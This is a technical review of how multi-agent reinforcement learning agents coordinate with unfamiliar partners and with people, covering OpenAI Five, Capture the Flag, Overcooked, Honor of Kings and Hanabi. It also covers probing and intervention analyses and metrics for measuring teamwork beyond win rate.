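At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG in April 2019, OpenAI presented a mode in which people and its agents played on the same team. The network had trained only with copies of itself, and OpenAI had assumed that cooperating with people would need dedicated training. Testers said they felt supported, learned from the agents and had fun. OpenAI's announcement gives no win rates for mixed teams, so these reports are its only evidence that the agents were good teammates.

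One of them came from the Dota 2 presenter Sheever, who said that her teammate, playing the hero Viper, "gave his life for me at some point". She thought it had trusted her to know what she was doing, and admitted she didn't. A hero trained with full reward sharing has good reason to die for a teammate who can use the opening, but the sacrifice is wasted if the teammate can't. The story suggests that the agent carried a habit from training over to a human partner and hadn't adjusted to how she played.

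In DeepMind's Capture the Flag tournament, teams of one person and one agent beat teams of two agents 5% of the time, and no other team with a person in it ever beat two agents. Jaderberg and colleagues conclude that the agents can cooperate with teammates they have never met.

The published ratings allow a rough check because they add up the two players' individual skill without accounting for how well the partners work together. They imply that an agent with a strong human partner should beat two agents 15% of the time, and an agent with an average human partner 4% of the time. The researchers counted the top fifth of the people as strong, so the overall win rate should be about 6%.

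The mixed pairs therefore did about as well as individual skill predicts. This is evidence against a severe clash of conventions, but not evidence of unusually good cooperation. It is weak evidence because the ratings come partly from the same games and the sample is small. With 40 people playing seven games each, the 5% represents at most 14 wins.

In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the other human players, according to a DeepMind blog post by Jaderberg and colleagues, which gives no figures. The players didn't know which partners were agents, so the ratings probably don't reflect their opinions of machines. But a partner who captures many flags may seem collaborative for that reason alone.

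RoboCup's drop-in player competition, which began in 2013, made partner swaps into a contest. Each side consisted of players from different teams whose programmers had not agreed on a strategy. The organisers scored players by their average goal difference over games with changing teammates, and in the Standard Platform League human judges also rated teamwork. Changing the teammates evens out the luck of being assigned strong or weak ones, but a fast robot with a hard kick improves the goal difference whoever its teammates are. The judges' marks come closer to measuring teamwork, but they rely on opinion.

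### Carrying a partner or adapting to one

OpenAI was encouraged by how easily its competitive system had become a cooperative one. If that optimism is right, training agents to win team games also makes them good partners, with no separate training for it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) are more sceptical in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They suggest that mixed teams in Dota 2 and Capture the Flag may have done well because the agents were strong enough individually to succeed without coordinating with anyone.

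A mixed team's win rate doesn't by itself show how well an agent cooperates with its partner. Suppose an agent and a person win 60% of their games against a fixed team. If the agent still wins 55% when the person stands idle, it was winning mostly on its own. If another agent, trained to play with this person, wins 80% with them, the first agent was failing to use much of the person's ability.

A more direct test would use two partners of equal skill and opposite conventions, such as one who always runs left and one who always runs right. An agent that scores alone does equally well with both and plays the same way each time. An agent that adapts also does well with both, but it passes left for one and right for the other. An agent with a fixed convention does well with only one. Neither the OpenAI Five announcement nor the Capture the Flag paper describes such a test.

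### Overcooked: cooperation without opponents

Carroll and colleagues explain why success against people is weak evidence of success with them. In their example, an agent moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the agent expects the person's best reply and picks the branch that guarantees it 3 points. If the person blunders, it gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if the person also chooses well. If the person chooses badly, both get 1, the worst result in the game. A team-versus-team match contains both situations, and a strong agent may gain more from its opponents' mistakes than it loses from its partner's.

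The researchers therefore removed the opponents. In their simplified version of Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it for a shared 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, neither cook can make and serve a soup alone, so one cannot carry the other.

For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data, one to serve as a training partner and the other as the test partner. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with themselves but far worse with the test partner, where they struggled to match a model that simply imitated human play. Agents from population-based training had the same trouble, so the Capture the Flag agents, which were trained with a similar method, may have the same weakness. Agents trained with the human model meant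 for training did much better with the test partner.

Part of the drop was unavoidable because the human model was a weaker cook than the agents. To find out how much, the researchers trained another agent directly with the human model. This pair scored less than two self-play agents, but much more than a self-play agent paired with the human model. The self-play agents were therefore losing points that a better-adapted partner could have won.

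In a typical failure, one pot is half full and another soup is finished. The person is better placed to add an onion, so the agent expects them to do that and goes to fetch a dish. But the person has decided to fetch a dish too. When paired with real people, agents trained on human data again did better in most kitchens, but their advantage was smaller than when they were paired with the imitation model.

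### Honor of Kings: people on teams of agents

The closest thing to this comparison in a team-versus-team game comes from Tencent. In Honor of Kings, players can send teammates commands such as "come and kill the dragon". Gao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games*, trained agents to send these commands and to choose which commands from teammates were worth following. They compared these agents with a version that ignored commands and one that followed a randomly chosen command. The opponents were always five of the agents that ignored commands, so a team of five such agents would win half its games.

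| People on the team of five | Agents ignore commands | Agents follow a random command | Agents choose a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One from the top 30% of players | 23% | 5% | 37% |
| One from the top 1% | 42% | 28% | 54% |
| Two from the top 1% | 26% | 18% | 39% |
| Three from the top 1% | 8% | 3% | 18% |

Teams of four agents that ignored commands and one above-average player won less than a quarter of their games. That result alone could reflect the person's weaker play or poor coordination. The differences along each row are easier to interpret, because the people and opponents are comparable and the agents have similar basic skills. With one player from the top 30%, choosing commands well added 14 percentage points to the win rate.

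The agents that chose commands also had an advantage of about 10 points when they played without people and could message one another. The researchers switched off those messages in the games with people, so the gain in the table must come mostly from exchanges between agents and people. The gain is good evidence that strong agents can leave much of what a human teammate could contribute unused. But these agents needed extra training and explicit signals to use that contribution, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that competitive skill alone makes agents good partners.

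Winning is also only part of what people want from a partner. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, asked 30 players about their goals, and a high individual score got more votes than victory. They then trained agents to help people reach four such goals. They first estimated what a person would achieve with ordinary agents, then credited the new agents only with improvements on that. Without this correction, agents also got credit for things the person would have done anyway, and in simulation they followed their partner around for the whole match and won far fewer games.

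With the corrected agents, players from the top 1% won 46.7% of their games instead of 52%, and players from the top 30% won 30% instead of 34%. Both groups did better on all four personal goals, and most participants preferred these agents. If people can prefer a partner they win less with, DeepMind's survey is weak evidence of how much the Capture the Flag agents' cooperation contributed to winning.

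### Training for partners an agent has never met

One approach is to stop agents from forming arbitrary conventions in the first place. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, train an agent with a copy of itself whose labels change at random:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi, \phi(\pi))\big],$$

where $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and payoffs of the game unchanged, such as swapping left and right.

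If the two soccer players have a third option, a pass straight back that scores 90% of the time when both choose it, self-play still settles on left or right, because each is worth 1. Under other-play, the partner's left turns into right half the time, so going left is worth only 0.5. The swap doesn't change the pass back, which is still worth 0.9, so the agent learns that instead. Another agent trained separately by the same method will choose it too, so the pair gives up a tenth of the best possible score but no longer needs luck to match.

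Hu and colleagues applied the method to Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a private code in which the hint "blue" tells the partner to play the first card from the left. A partner who doesn't know the code will think the hint is about blue cards. Shuffling the colours in training makes such a code useless. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) report that other-play improved results with unfamiliar agents and with people, but needs a list of the game's symmetries, which are hard to compute.

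Another approach is to let conventions form and have the agent practise with partners that follow many different ones. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained a set of self-play agents and saved copies from earlier in their training, which play less well. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with all of these partners, a method called Fictitious Co-Play. In Overcooked, agents trained this way scored significantly higher with unfamiliar agents and with people than agents trained by self-play, in a population, or with a model of human play. People also strongly preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents.

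Neither approach did well in a harder test in 2025. Dizdarević and colleagues trained human-like AI players on more than 100,000 two-player games of Hanabi played by people, refined them with reinforcement learning, and used them as test partners. A perfect game scores 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets 0.

| Who joined the human-like player | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
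| Another human-like player | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning agent | 21.04 | 22 |
| Agent trained with a model of human play | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play agent | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-play agent | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play agent | 10.16 | 14 |

The best self-play systems average more than 24 points with their own partners. The other-play agent's median score is well above its average, which suggests many good games and a sizeable number of very bad ones. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had practised with 144 partners, but evidently few of them used hints as people do. Off-belief learning did best without any human data. It builds conventions from what a hint literally reveals, so independently trained agents are less likely to develop different ones.

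The same test shows how much it helps to know a partner's conventions. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 5.43 in the two-player game when its prompt described only the current position, and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the human players' conventions. Those averages come from only 100 games, and language models have improved a great deal since.

### Results from 2026

Better-controlled comparisons have made the ranking of these methods less clear. *JaxAHT* gave competing methods equal amounts of training and tried up to 140 settings for most of them. No method was best in every game, and Fictitious Co-Play performed about as well as several newer methods designed to improve on it. Giving an agent an explicit model of its teammate helped in Overcooked, where partners need to take on different roles, but hurt performance in a small version of Hanabi.

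Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the surroundings as well as the partners. In one task, two agents earned a reward only if they met at one of two locations. An agent trained by self-play on many layouts handled new layouts but did worse with new partners. When both the layout and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners on many layouts.

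In Zhang and colleagues' task, agents still formed conventions when only the layouts changed. This is relevant to Capture the Flag, where DeepMind varied both the maps and the partners. Zhang and colleagues' method also did best when playing with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens it had never trained on, and the participants rated it the most adaptable.

In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) encourage agents to attend to the same visible objects as their partners. This improved coordination with unknown partners, perhaps because a new partner can see the same objects but would not understand a private code.

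Cross-play usually pairs agents that ran the same code from different random starting points, which is an easier test than pairing agents built by different engineers. Wolski and colleagues wrote 22 variants of other-play for the cooperative game Yokai and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents averaged 4.89 points with partners from the same variant and 4.85 with partners from other variants, so ordinary cross-play was a fair substitute for the harder test, at least for this method and game.

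It may not be a fair substitute for people. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitation models in Overcooked did not cover the full range of human play. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings hold with real partners, and describes a planned 100-person study to check this. Each person will play alone and with four types of agent, so the researchers can compare the person's results with each agent to their results alone.

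## Behavioural analysis: coordination without messages

Swapping partners shows whether an agent can coordinate with a stranger, but not how it does so. Most of the learned teams described so far could not send messages during a match. They relied on implicit coordination, acting together through what they observed and the habits they shared. To find out how this works, researchers have examined agents' internal states, sorted their behaviour into types and moved their teammates to see what changes.

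### Five ways to act together

Teammates may act together because they see the same game state. About 18 minutes into the first game against OG, OpenAI Five killed three human heroes in a row, gathered all its heroes in the middle lane and advanced. All five networks had the same information about the kills, so each could have switched to attacking separately.

Running the same policy also lets teammates split up. In the same game, the heroes Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacked a tower in the bottom lane. A single network can learn which heroes should attack in a given situation and which should stay away, so if all five run it on nearly the same inputs, they will usually agree on who does what.

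A player can also coordinate with a teammate by watching how they move. Capture the Flag agents sometimes followed a teammate who was carrying the flag. On an unfamiliar map, the follower can't know the route in advance, so it has to keep watching the carrier.

Because of conventions learned in training, players need to watch each other less. In DeepMind's two-against-two soccer, a player near the sideline often kicked the ball to the centre, and Liu and colleagues saw teammates change direction in time to receive it. That run is useful only if the other player usually passes there.

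A player can also guide a teammate by changing the environment. When a Capture the Flag player scores, the captured flag reappears in the enemy base, where a teammate may already be waiting to pick it up. The teammate can respond to the flag without seeing who scored.

A single play can combine several of these ways of coordinating. Some depend more than others on who the partner is. A pass to the centre can fail if a new teammate has different habits, but players can still coordinate around the flag's return, because it reappears no matter who captured it last.

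### What OpenAI Five's heroes shared

OpenAI's statement that its heroes had no explicit communication channel described the system in June 2018. The final system had the cross-hero pool. Berner and colleagues don't include the pool in their list of major changes to the network during training, so it is unclear when OpenAI added it.

Each of the five networks first turned its observations into a long list of numbers and added a description of the hero it controlled. After another layer of processing, the pool compared the first quarter of the list across the five networks. If $v_{i,k}$ is the number at position $k$ in hero $i$'s list, the pooled value is

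$$m_k = \max(v_{1,k}, v_{2,k}, v_{3,k}, v_{4,k}, v_{5,k}).$$

Suppose the list had only eight numbers, so that the pool covered the first two:

| Network | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hero A | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hero B | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Hero C | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hero D | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Hero E | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Pooled value, for all five** | **0.9** | **0.7** |

Suppose also that position 1 is high when a dangerous spell covers the ground around a hero. Only hero B's network computes a high value, 0.9, but pooling gives that value to all five networks, so hero A could respond to a danger outside its own local map. The pooled value doesn't show which hero it came from. Training could get around this by using different positions for different heroes, since each network also receives a description of its own hero.

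The pool came before the part of the network that held each hero's memory, so a plan stored there could not enter the pool directly. It could affect the pool indirectly, because the inputs that differed between heroes included each hero's previous action and its target. If something in a hero's memory influenced its choice of action, information about that action could enter the pool at the next step, about an eighth of a second later.

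OpenAI Five's heroes therefore could not choose to send each other messages, but numbers computed for one hero did reach the others. It is unknown whether this helped. Berner and colleagues never trained a version without the inputs that differed between heroes, and they say these inputs may not have been needed. If so, the pool may have made little difference. Otherwise, the inputs may have helped only the hero that received them, or they may have helped its teammates through the pool. OpenAI Five's wins don't show which of these is true.

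The effect may be small, because many of the differing inputs, such as the distance from a hero to each enemy, can be calculated from positions that all five networks already received. But removing those inputs would not fully test the pool, because the description of the controlled hero would still make the five lists differ. A better experiment would train one version with the pool and another in which each network kept its own numbers, then compare how they play.

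Each hero had its own memory and sampled its actions separately, but all five ran copies of one network, so even without the pool they would be a poor example of separate minds learning to understand one another.

### Predicting who will join an attack

Berner and colleagues also asked whether a hero that damages a tower is carrying out a plan or just attacking whatever is nearby. They trained small additional networks to predict, from each hero's internal state, whether that hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building. The training signal did not flow back into the main network, so the predictors could read a hero's internal state but not influence what it contained.

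In the first game against OG, the predictions for all five heroes sometimes rose together before a joint attack. In a few attacks, the predictions left out one or two heroes, and the replay showed those heroes busy elsewhere on the map. The internal states distinguished the heroes who would attack from those who wouldn't, which is better evidence of a division of work than a single team-wide forecast would be.

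The predictions also changed when the opponents responded. Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden's predicted participation rose as they attacked the bottom tower, then fell to zero when human heroes chased them away. Computer-controlled soldiers destroyed the tower half a minute later. In another attack, all five heroes targeted a tower in the middle lane, but most left to chase the defenders just before it fell, and their predictions dropped.

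*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019) used similar predictors and reports evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In one example, the predictors indicated an attack on the middle towers. Fifty-five seconds later, the team was about to destroy them, and the forecast also included towers inside the enemy base, which the team attacked 29 seconds after that.

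However, a correct forecast does not have to come from a plan. A spectator who sees three dead defenders can also predict an attack. The same kind of predictor forecast which buildings the enemy team would destroy, and OpenAI Five's heroes were not planning those attacks. Raiman and colleagues did not compare their predictors with one that saw only the current state of the game, so it is hard to tell how much of the forecast came from an intention in the hero's memory and how much from the situation on the map.

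Agreement between the heroes is even weaker evidence that they planned together, because copies of one program will agree if they receive the same inputs. To test for a plan, researchers could change the part of one hero's memory that predicts an attack and leave the game unchanged. If the hero then stayed away from the attack, that information was guiding its behaviour. If its teammates also changed their behaviour after seeing this, they were taking its participation into account.

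These predictions are also relevant to OpenAI's games with mixed teams. Raiman and colleagues report that the agents could communicate aspects of their plans to human teammates, so people had information beyond the agents' movements. The games were therefore not a pure test of implicit coordination between people and agents.

### One screen each in Capture the Flag

The Capture the Flag agents neither pooled information nor shared a view, so each agent's information about a teammate came only from its own screen and memory. Jaderberg and colleagues tested what the agents retained with 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had seen its teammate recently or would soon be in the opponents' base. They asked each question at five points in time, from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 features.

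For each feature, the researchers trained a linear probe. If $h$ is the list of numbers in the agent's memory, the probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and estimates the probability of "yes" as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot h+b)}}.$$

The probes learned from 4.5 million game situations. In predicting whether both flags were lying away from their bases, they scored 91% for the full agent and 70% for an agent trained by self-play with hand-set rewards. The score is the chance that the probe gives a random "yes" situation a higher probability than a random "no" situation, so guessing would score 50%. Information about the bases and flags appeared early in training, before information about the teammate's situation.

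The agents also developed a single neuron that was active when the teammate held the flag. The probes could find this information after about 45,000 training games, when it was still spread over many neurons. The single neuron emerged at about 200,000 games. The researchers counted neurons whose activation, compared with one threshold, gave the correct answer to a question more than 97% of the time. The full agent had four such neurons, and the self-play agent had two.

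An agent with this neuron had information that would help it decide whether to escort its teammate or wait for the next flag. But it didn't need to work out what its teammate was doing, because the screen displayed the status of the flags. Finding information with a probe or in a selective neuron also doesn't show whether the agent uses it. A more direct test would be to switch off the neuron during play and check whether the agent still supports a flag carrier.

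Jaderberg and colleagues analysed behaviour by cutting games into two-second pieces and describing each time step with 56 yes-or-no features, including distances, rooms, flags and whether the teammate was visible. One program compressed each piece into 128 numbers, and another sorted the pieces into 32 clusters. Some clusters matched tactics that people recognise, such as defending the home base, waiting in the enemy base or following a teammate.

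Following a teammate became common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Waiting in the enemy base appeared early, and defending the home base became more frequent towards the end. The agents kept getting stronger over this period, so the decline in following does not mean their teamwork got worse. Two players who stay together can protect a flag carrier, but they leave the rest of the map to their opponents, so the later agents may have found it more useful to split up.

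A player 10 metres behind a flag carrier may be escorting it or returning to base by the same corridor. The clusters can't distinguish the two, because both would look like following.

### Acting together or reacting alike

Two Capture the Flag players can look well coordinated without responding to each other. Suppose both defend whenever an opponent has their flag and attack otherwise. Their choices always match, but each player responds only to the flag and would do the same if its teammate stood still.

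Coordination can also be hard to see. One player may stay at home because the other has gone to attack. The two players always do different things, but each one's choice depends on the other's.

Players who react separately can still cooperate well and win many games, because training may have shaped their reactions to fit together. Whether they also watch their teammates matters when a teammate does something unexpected. If an opponent tags the usual defender, a player who watches its teammate may go back to cover the base, while one who responds only to the flag will keep attacking until it is too late to defend.

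Researchers often call behaviour coordinated because it looks coordinated. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) reports "implicit coordination" in two-against-two simulated soccer, and one of its measures is how often teammates are more than 5 metres apart. A player could keep that distance by watching its teammate, or by always running to the same part of the field. *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) gives a more suggestive example from training with two attackers and one defender, in which one attacker waited and drew the defender closer as part of what the paper calls a coordinated attack. One could check this interpretation by moving the other attacker out of position and seeing whether the first still waited.

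### Changing the teammate

An intervention changes something about the teammate and leaves the rest of the situation as it was. Different changes test different routes. In Capture the Flag, they could look like this:

| Change | Example | What a different response would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Move the teammate | Put it in another corridor | The player uses its teammate's position |
| Hide it | Remove it from the image but keep the flag display | The player needs to see its teammate, and the flag's status is not enough |
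| Delay it | Show where it was one second ago | The player times its actions by its teammate's current movement |
| Replace it | Use an agent from another training run | The player adjusts to how its partner behaves |

Moving the teammate is the best-studied of these. In 2019, Liu and colleagues took situations from their soccer matches, replaced the teammate's position with ten other possible positions, and measured how much the player's action probabilities changed. Write $o$ for the original observation and $o'$ for the same observation with the teammate moved. The teammate's influence is then the average of

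$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o') \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid o)\big) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid o') \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid o')}{\pi(a \mid o)}.$$

If a player passes left 90% of the time when its teammate is on the left and 10% of the time when the teammate is on the right, the value is 1.76. If the player ignores the teammate's position, the value is 0, even if the two appear to play well together.

The teammate's influence began to grow at about the time the players stopped crowding the ball. It was also larger than either opponent's influence, which is good evidence that the players did more than react separately to the ball. The researchers measured this only in a version whose policy had no memory, so the result may not hold exactly for their other agents.

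The humanoid players of 2021 showed a similar change. After about five hours of training, Liu and colleagues found that moving the ball had 40 times as much influence on a player as moving its teammate. By the end of the six weeks, the ratio was less than 5. These players did have memories, so the researchers measured the influence at the first moment of a match, with each memory in a random state. The result is therefore weak evidence of how a player responds to a teammate it has watched for half a minute.

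A player can respond strongly to a teammate and still respond badly, for example by always kicking the ball to the wrong side. The researchers checked for this by placing one player deep in its own half and a teammate on the left or right wing. Early in training, the first player sent the ball towards its teammate's side less than half the time. By the end it did so about 60% of the time, a modest preference compared with the 50% or so expected from a player who ignored the teammate. Both players' networks had also come to predict a better chance of scoring when the ball went towards the teammate, which makes it less likely that the preference was an accidental habit.

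Moving a teammate can affect an agent through several routes at once. Hiding the teammate from the agent, or delaying the agent's view of it, would help separate these routes. Jaderberg and colleagues delayed everything the agents saw when they tested reaction times, so their test can't isolate the teammate's effect. In OpenAI Five, hiding a teammate from one network would also require blocking the pool that the networks share, because information about the teammate could still arrive from the other four.

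Tests that hide a teammate can be misleading, because an agent that has never played without a visible teammate may behave strangely when one vanishes, even if it normally pays teammates little attention. Hiding an opponent for the same length of time would give a useful comparison. Researchers could also hide teammates occasionally during training, though that might produce agents that rely on them less.

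In the partner-swap tests, the new teammate may differ from the original in skill as well as habits. Researchers can reduce this problem by instead replaying the original teammate's recorded movements from the same starting position. These movements are just as skilful at first, but they don't change in response to the partner. If the pair does worse, at least some of their coordination depended on the teammate's responses.

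### Implicit coordination in recent work

Recent research outside these games deliberately designs agents to coordinate implicitly. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes agents that signal through their actions or through changes they make to the environment. The receivers must then distinguish signals from ordinary side effects. The review finds that such methods often perform worse than explicit messages, because an action that conveys information may not be the best one for the task. For instance, a soccer player who runs left to signal a pass may leave a gap on the right.

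In an electricity network, the environment already carries a useful signal. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) describes agents that trade energy locally. A fall in the network's frequency signals to every agent that it should generate more power or use less, and a change in price gives it information about what its neighbours are doing. The agents coordinate through the environment, but the inference problem remains, because an agent can respond correctly to the frequency without representing any other agent.

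Other methods use messages only during training. In *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), agents exchange messages while they learn, then coordinate without them by relying on what each agent's own network has learned to infer. OpenAI Five, by contrast, kept its pool during matches.

*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that training with central components reveals little about how coordination arises by itself, because the method already enforces coordination. The paper therefore studies agents that learn separately. By that standard, the Capture the Flag agents and the 2019 soccer agents are more informative than OpenAI Five, since each learned from its own experience with changing teammates. Neither group was fully independent, though, because population-based training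 copied successful agents.

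## Measuring coordination beyond win rate

Most studies of team games report how often a team wins, a figure that mixes teamwork with individual skills such as aim.

Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, measured how much coordination can differ between teams with similar scores. They trained teams to divide up tasks scattered over a map, with no opponents. If several agents picked the same task, the nearest kept it and the others lost a turn. In 121 of 276 comparisons between learning methods, the two teams' average scores differed by at most 1%. In 38 of those 121, one team lost at least twice as many turns to these clashes as the other.

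### Ratings that add up

The Capture the Flag ratings assume that a team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths. If $\psi_i$ is player $i$'s rating, Jaderberg and colleagues put the probability that the blue team beats the red team at

$$\Pr(\text{blue wins}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_{\text{blue}}-R_{\text{red}})/400}}, \qquad R_{\text{team}} = \sum_{i \in \text{team}} \psi_i.$$

The ratings were the ones that made the observed results most likely. A draw counted as half a win, and one scripted bot was fixed at 1,000 points to anchor the scale.

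Suppose agent A has a rating 50 points above agent B's, and the results come out as follows.

| Match | Rating difference | Predicted wins | Invented result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA against BB | 100 | 64% | 64% |
| AB against BB | 50 | 57% | 45% |

A win rate of 45% corresponds to a difference of −35 points. Replacing one B with an A therefore makes the team 35 points worse, and then replacing the other B makes it 135 points better. Under the formula, each replacement should add 50 points, but A's advantage depends on playing with a copy of itself.

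The departure from the additive prediction is

$$D = R_{AA} + R_{BB} - 2R_{AB},$$

where each $R$ is now the pair's measured strength. It is 0 if ratings add up and 170 in the example. A negative value means that mixed pairs do better, as they might if A attacks well and B defends well.

$D$ describes the pair, so it can't show whether A or B is the difficult partner. It also takes many games to measure. After 100 games, a win rate typically has an error of about 5 percentage points, so the 12-point shortfall would be detectable. Detecting a 3-point shortfall would take more than 1,000 games, far more than the mixed pairs of people and agents played in DeepMind's tournament.

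Fitting the ratings can also hide a clash between partners. If the fit includes AB's results, it lowers A's rating to account for them, and the clash looks like a lack of skill. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the ratings to some pairings and predicting the results of others.

One-against-one games offer another check. Jaderberg and colleagues ran tournaments with one to four players a side, mainly to test whether agents trained in pairs could cope with other team sizes. Under the formula, players each rated 50 points above their opponents win 57% of games alone, 64% in pairs and 76% in fours. A win rate that grows with team size is therefore evidence of teamwork only if it grows faster than this.

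### What each player contributes

A player's marginal contribution is the team's result with that player minus its result with a stand-in. Gao and colleagues applied this idea in Honor of Kings by crediting agents only with improvements on what a person would have achieved anyway.

Marginal contributions don't add up to the team's result when players depend on each other. If a pass and a shot are both necessary for a goal, removing either player loses the whole goal, so each gets credit for all of it. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this double counting. It imagines the players joining the team one at a time and averages each player's contribution over all possible orders:

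$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(\text{players before } i, \text{ plus } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of players and $v$ is the team's win rate with only those players present and stand-ins in the other places. Here are two invented teams:

| Players present | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Only A | 30% | 50% |
| Only B | 20% | 40% |
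| A and B | 80% | 80% |

In team 1, A adds 20 points if it joins first and 60 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 40. B's is 30, and the two values add up to the 70-point improvement over two stand-ins. In team 2, A adds 40 points and B adds 30 in either order, so the Shapley values are the same. However, playing together adds 40 points beyond the players' separate contributions in team 1 and nothing in team 2. The Shapley value divides credit fairly, but it hides the gain from teamwork by dividing it among the players. The interaction has to be calculated separately, as $v(AB) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$.

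The choice of stand-in also matters. An idle stand-in may leave the other players in situations they never met in training, and a strong one makes every player look dispensable. A team of five has 32 combinations to test, and a team of eleven has 2,048.

AlphaStar plays without teammates, but Shapley values can also be calculated for its training partners. DeepMind measured the gain from league exploiters only in a league that already had main exploiters. Calculating Shapley values would also require testing a league with league exploiters but no main exploiters, because the gain from each type may depend on the order in which they are added.

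### What a drop with new partners measures

The cross-play gap can also expose teams that succeed without observing anything. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to predict one another's actions for a shared reward. Each agent normally saw what its two neighbours had just done, but the researchers also trained "blind" agents that saw nothing.

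The blind agents scored about 9, and the sighted agents scored between 9.6 and 10. Predicting a teammate is easy if all the agents have settled on a simple pattern of actions. When the researchers replaced two of the four agents with programs that followed fixed rules, scores fell to between 4 and 5 for every type of team. They then trained agents from scratch with partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to recognise the cycle, but blind agents failed, so the learning method could produce responsive agents when the task required them.

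A small gap is harder to interpret, even if no agent is making up for a weak partner. The agents may adapt well, the task may need no coordination, or all the training runs may have settled on the same convention.

### Dependence between teammates' actions

Because teammates can act alike without responding to each other, researchers have to ask whether the players' actions are still linked after accounting for the shared situation. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, measured this as

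$$I(A_i; A_j \mid O_i, O_j) = H(A_j \mid O_i, O_j) - H(A_j \mid A_i, O_i, O_j).$$

$A$ is an agent's action, $O$ is its current observation and $H$ is uncertainty. The result is how much knowing one agent's action reduces uncertainty about the other's, given both agents' current observations.

Suppose two attackers always face the same situation and must choose the same wing. If they both follow a shared hidden coin toss, knowing one player's choice removes all uncertainty about the other's, and the mutual information between their choices is 1 bit. If they toss separate coins, it is 0. It is also 0 if both always go left, because there is no uncertainty to remove. The measure therefore can't distinguish a team with a perfect fixed convention from a team with no coordination.

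Tessera and colleagues also measured links over time. Their directed measure averages, over a match of $T$ steps,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\text{past of } i;\, A_{j,t} \mid \text{past of } j),$$

which is how much agent $i$'s past helps predict agent $j$'s next action beyond what $j$'s own past reveals. To allow for chance, they shuffled each agent's actions within a match, recalculated both measures, and counted a link only if the real value was higher than the average shuffled one.

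Across 37 cooperative scenarios, they found same-moment links in 24 and directed links in 30. These counts are generous, since a scenario counted if just one agent under one training method showed the link. In Overcooked, all five original kitchens showed same-moment links and two showed directed links, which the researchers attribute to rigid conventions about position.

Neither measure proves that one agent responds to another. Suppose a scout sees an enemy and turns to fight, and a second later its teammate sees the same enemy and turns too. The scout's earlier action predicts the teammate's, even if the teammate never looks at the scout. The paper's rule for directed links refers to causal influence, but according to its discussion, the measures capture only statistical dependence.

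If two agents have no memory and draw their actions separately, their actions must be independent once both observations are known. Any real link found by the same-moment measure must therefore come from something they remember or some other source of shared randomness. In practice, the measure can account for complicated observations only approximately, and whatever it misses may look like coordination. Shuffling doesn't fully correct for this, because it also breaks the connection between each agent's action and what that agent saw.

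### Testing for influence

Researchers can separate the scout's influence from the enemy's by changing only what the scout does. If $\pi_j(\cdot \mid \text{do}(a))$ is the teammate's choice of action after the researchers force the first player to take action $a$, and $\bar\pi_j$ is the average over the first player's usual actions, one measure of influence is

$$\sum_a P(a)\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_j(\cdot \mid \text{do}(a)) \,\|\, \bar\pi_j\big).$$

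If a soccer player passes left 90% of the time when its teammate runs left and 10% of the time when the teammate runs right, and the two runs are equally common, the teammate's influence on the pass is 0.37.

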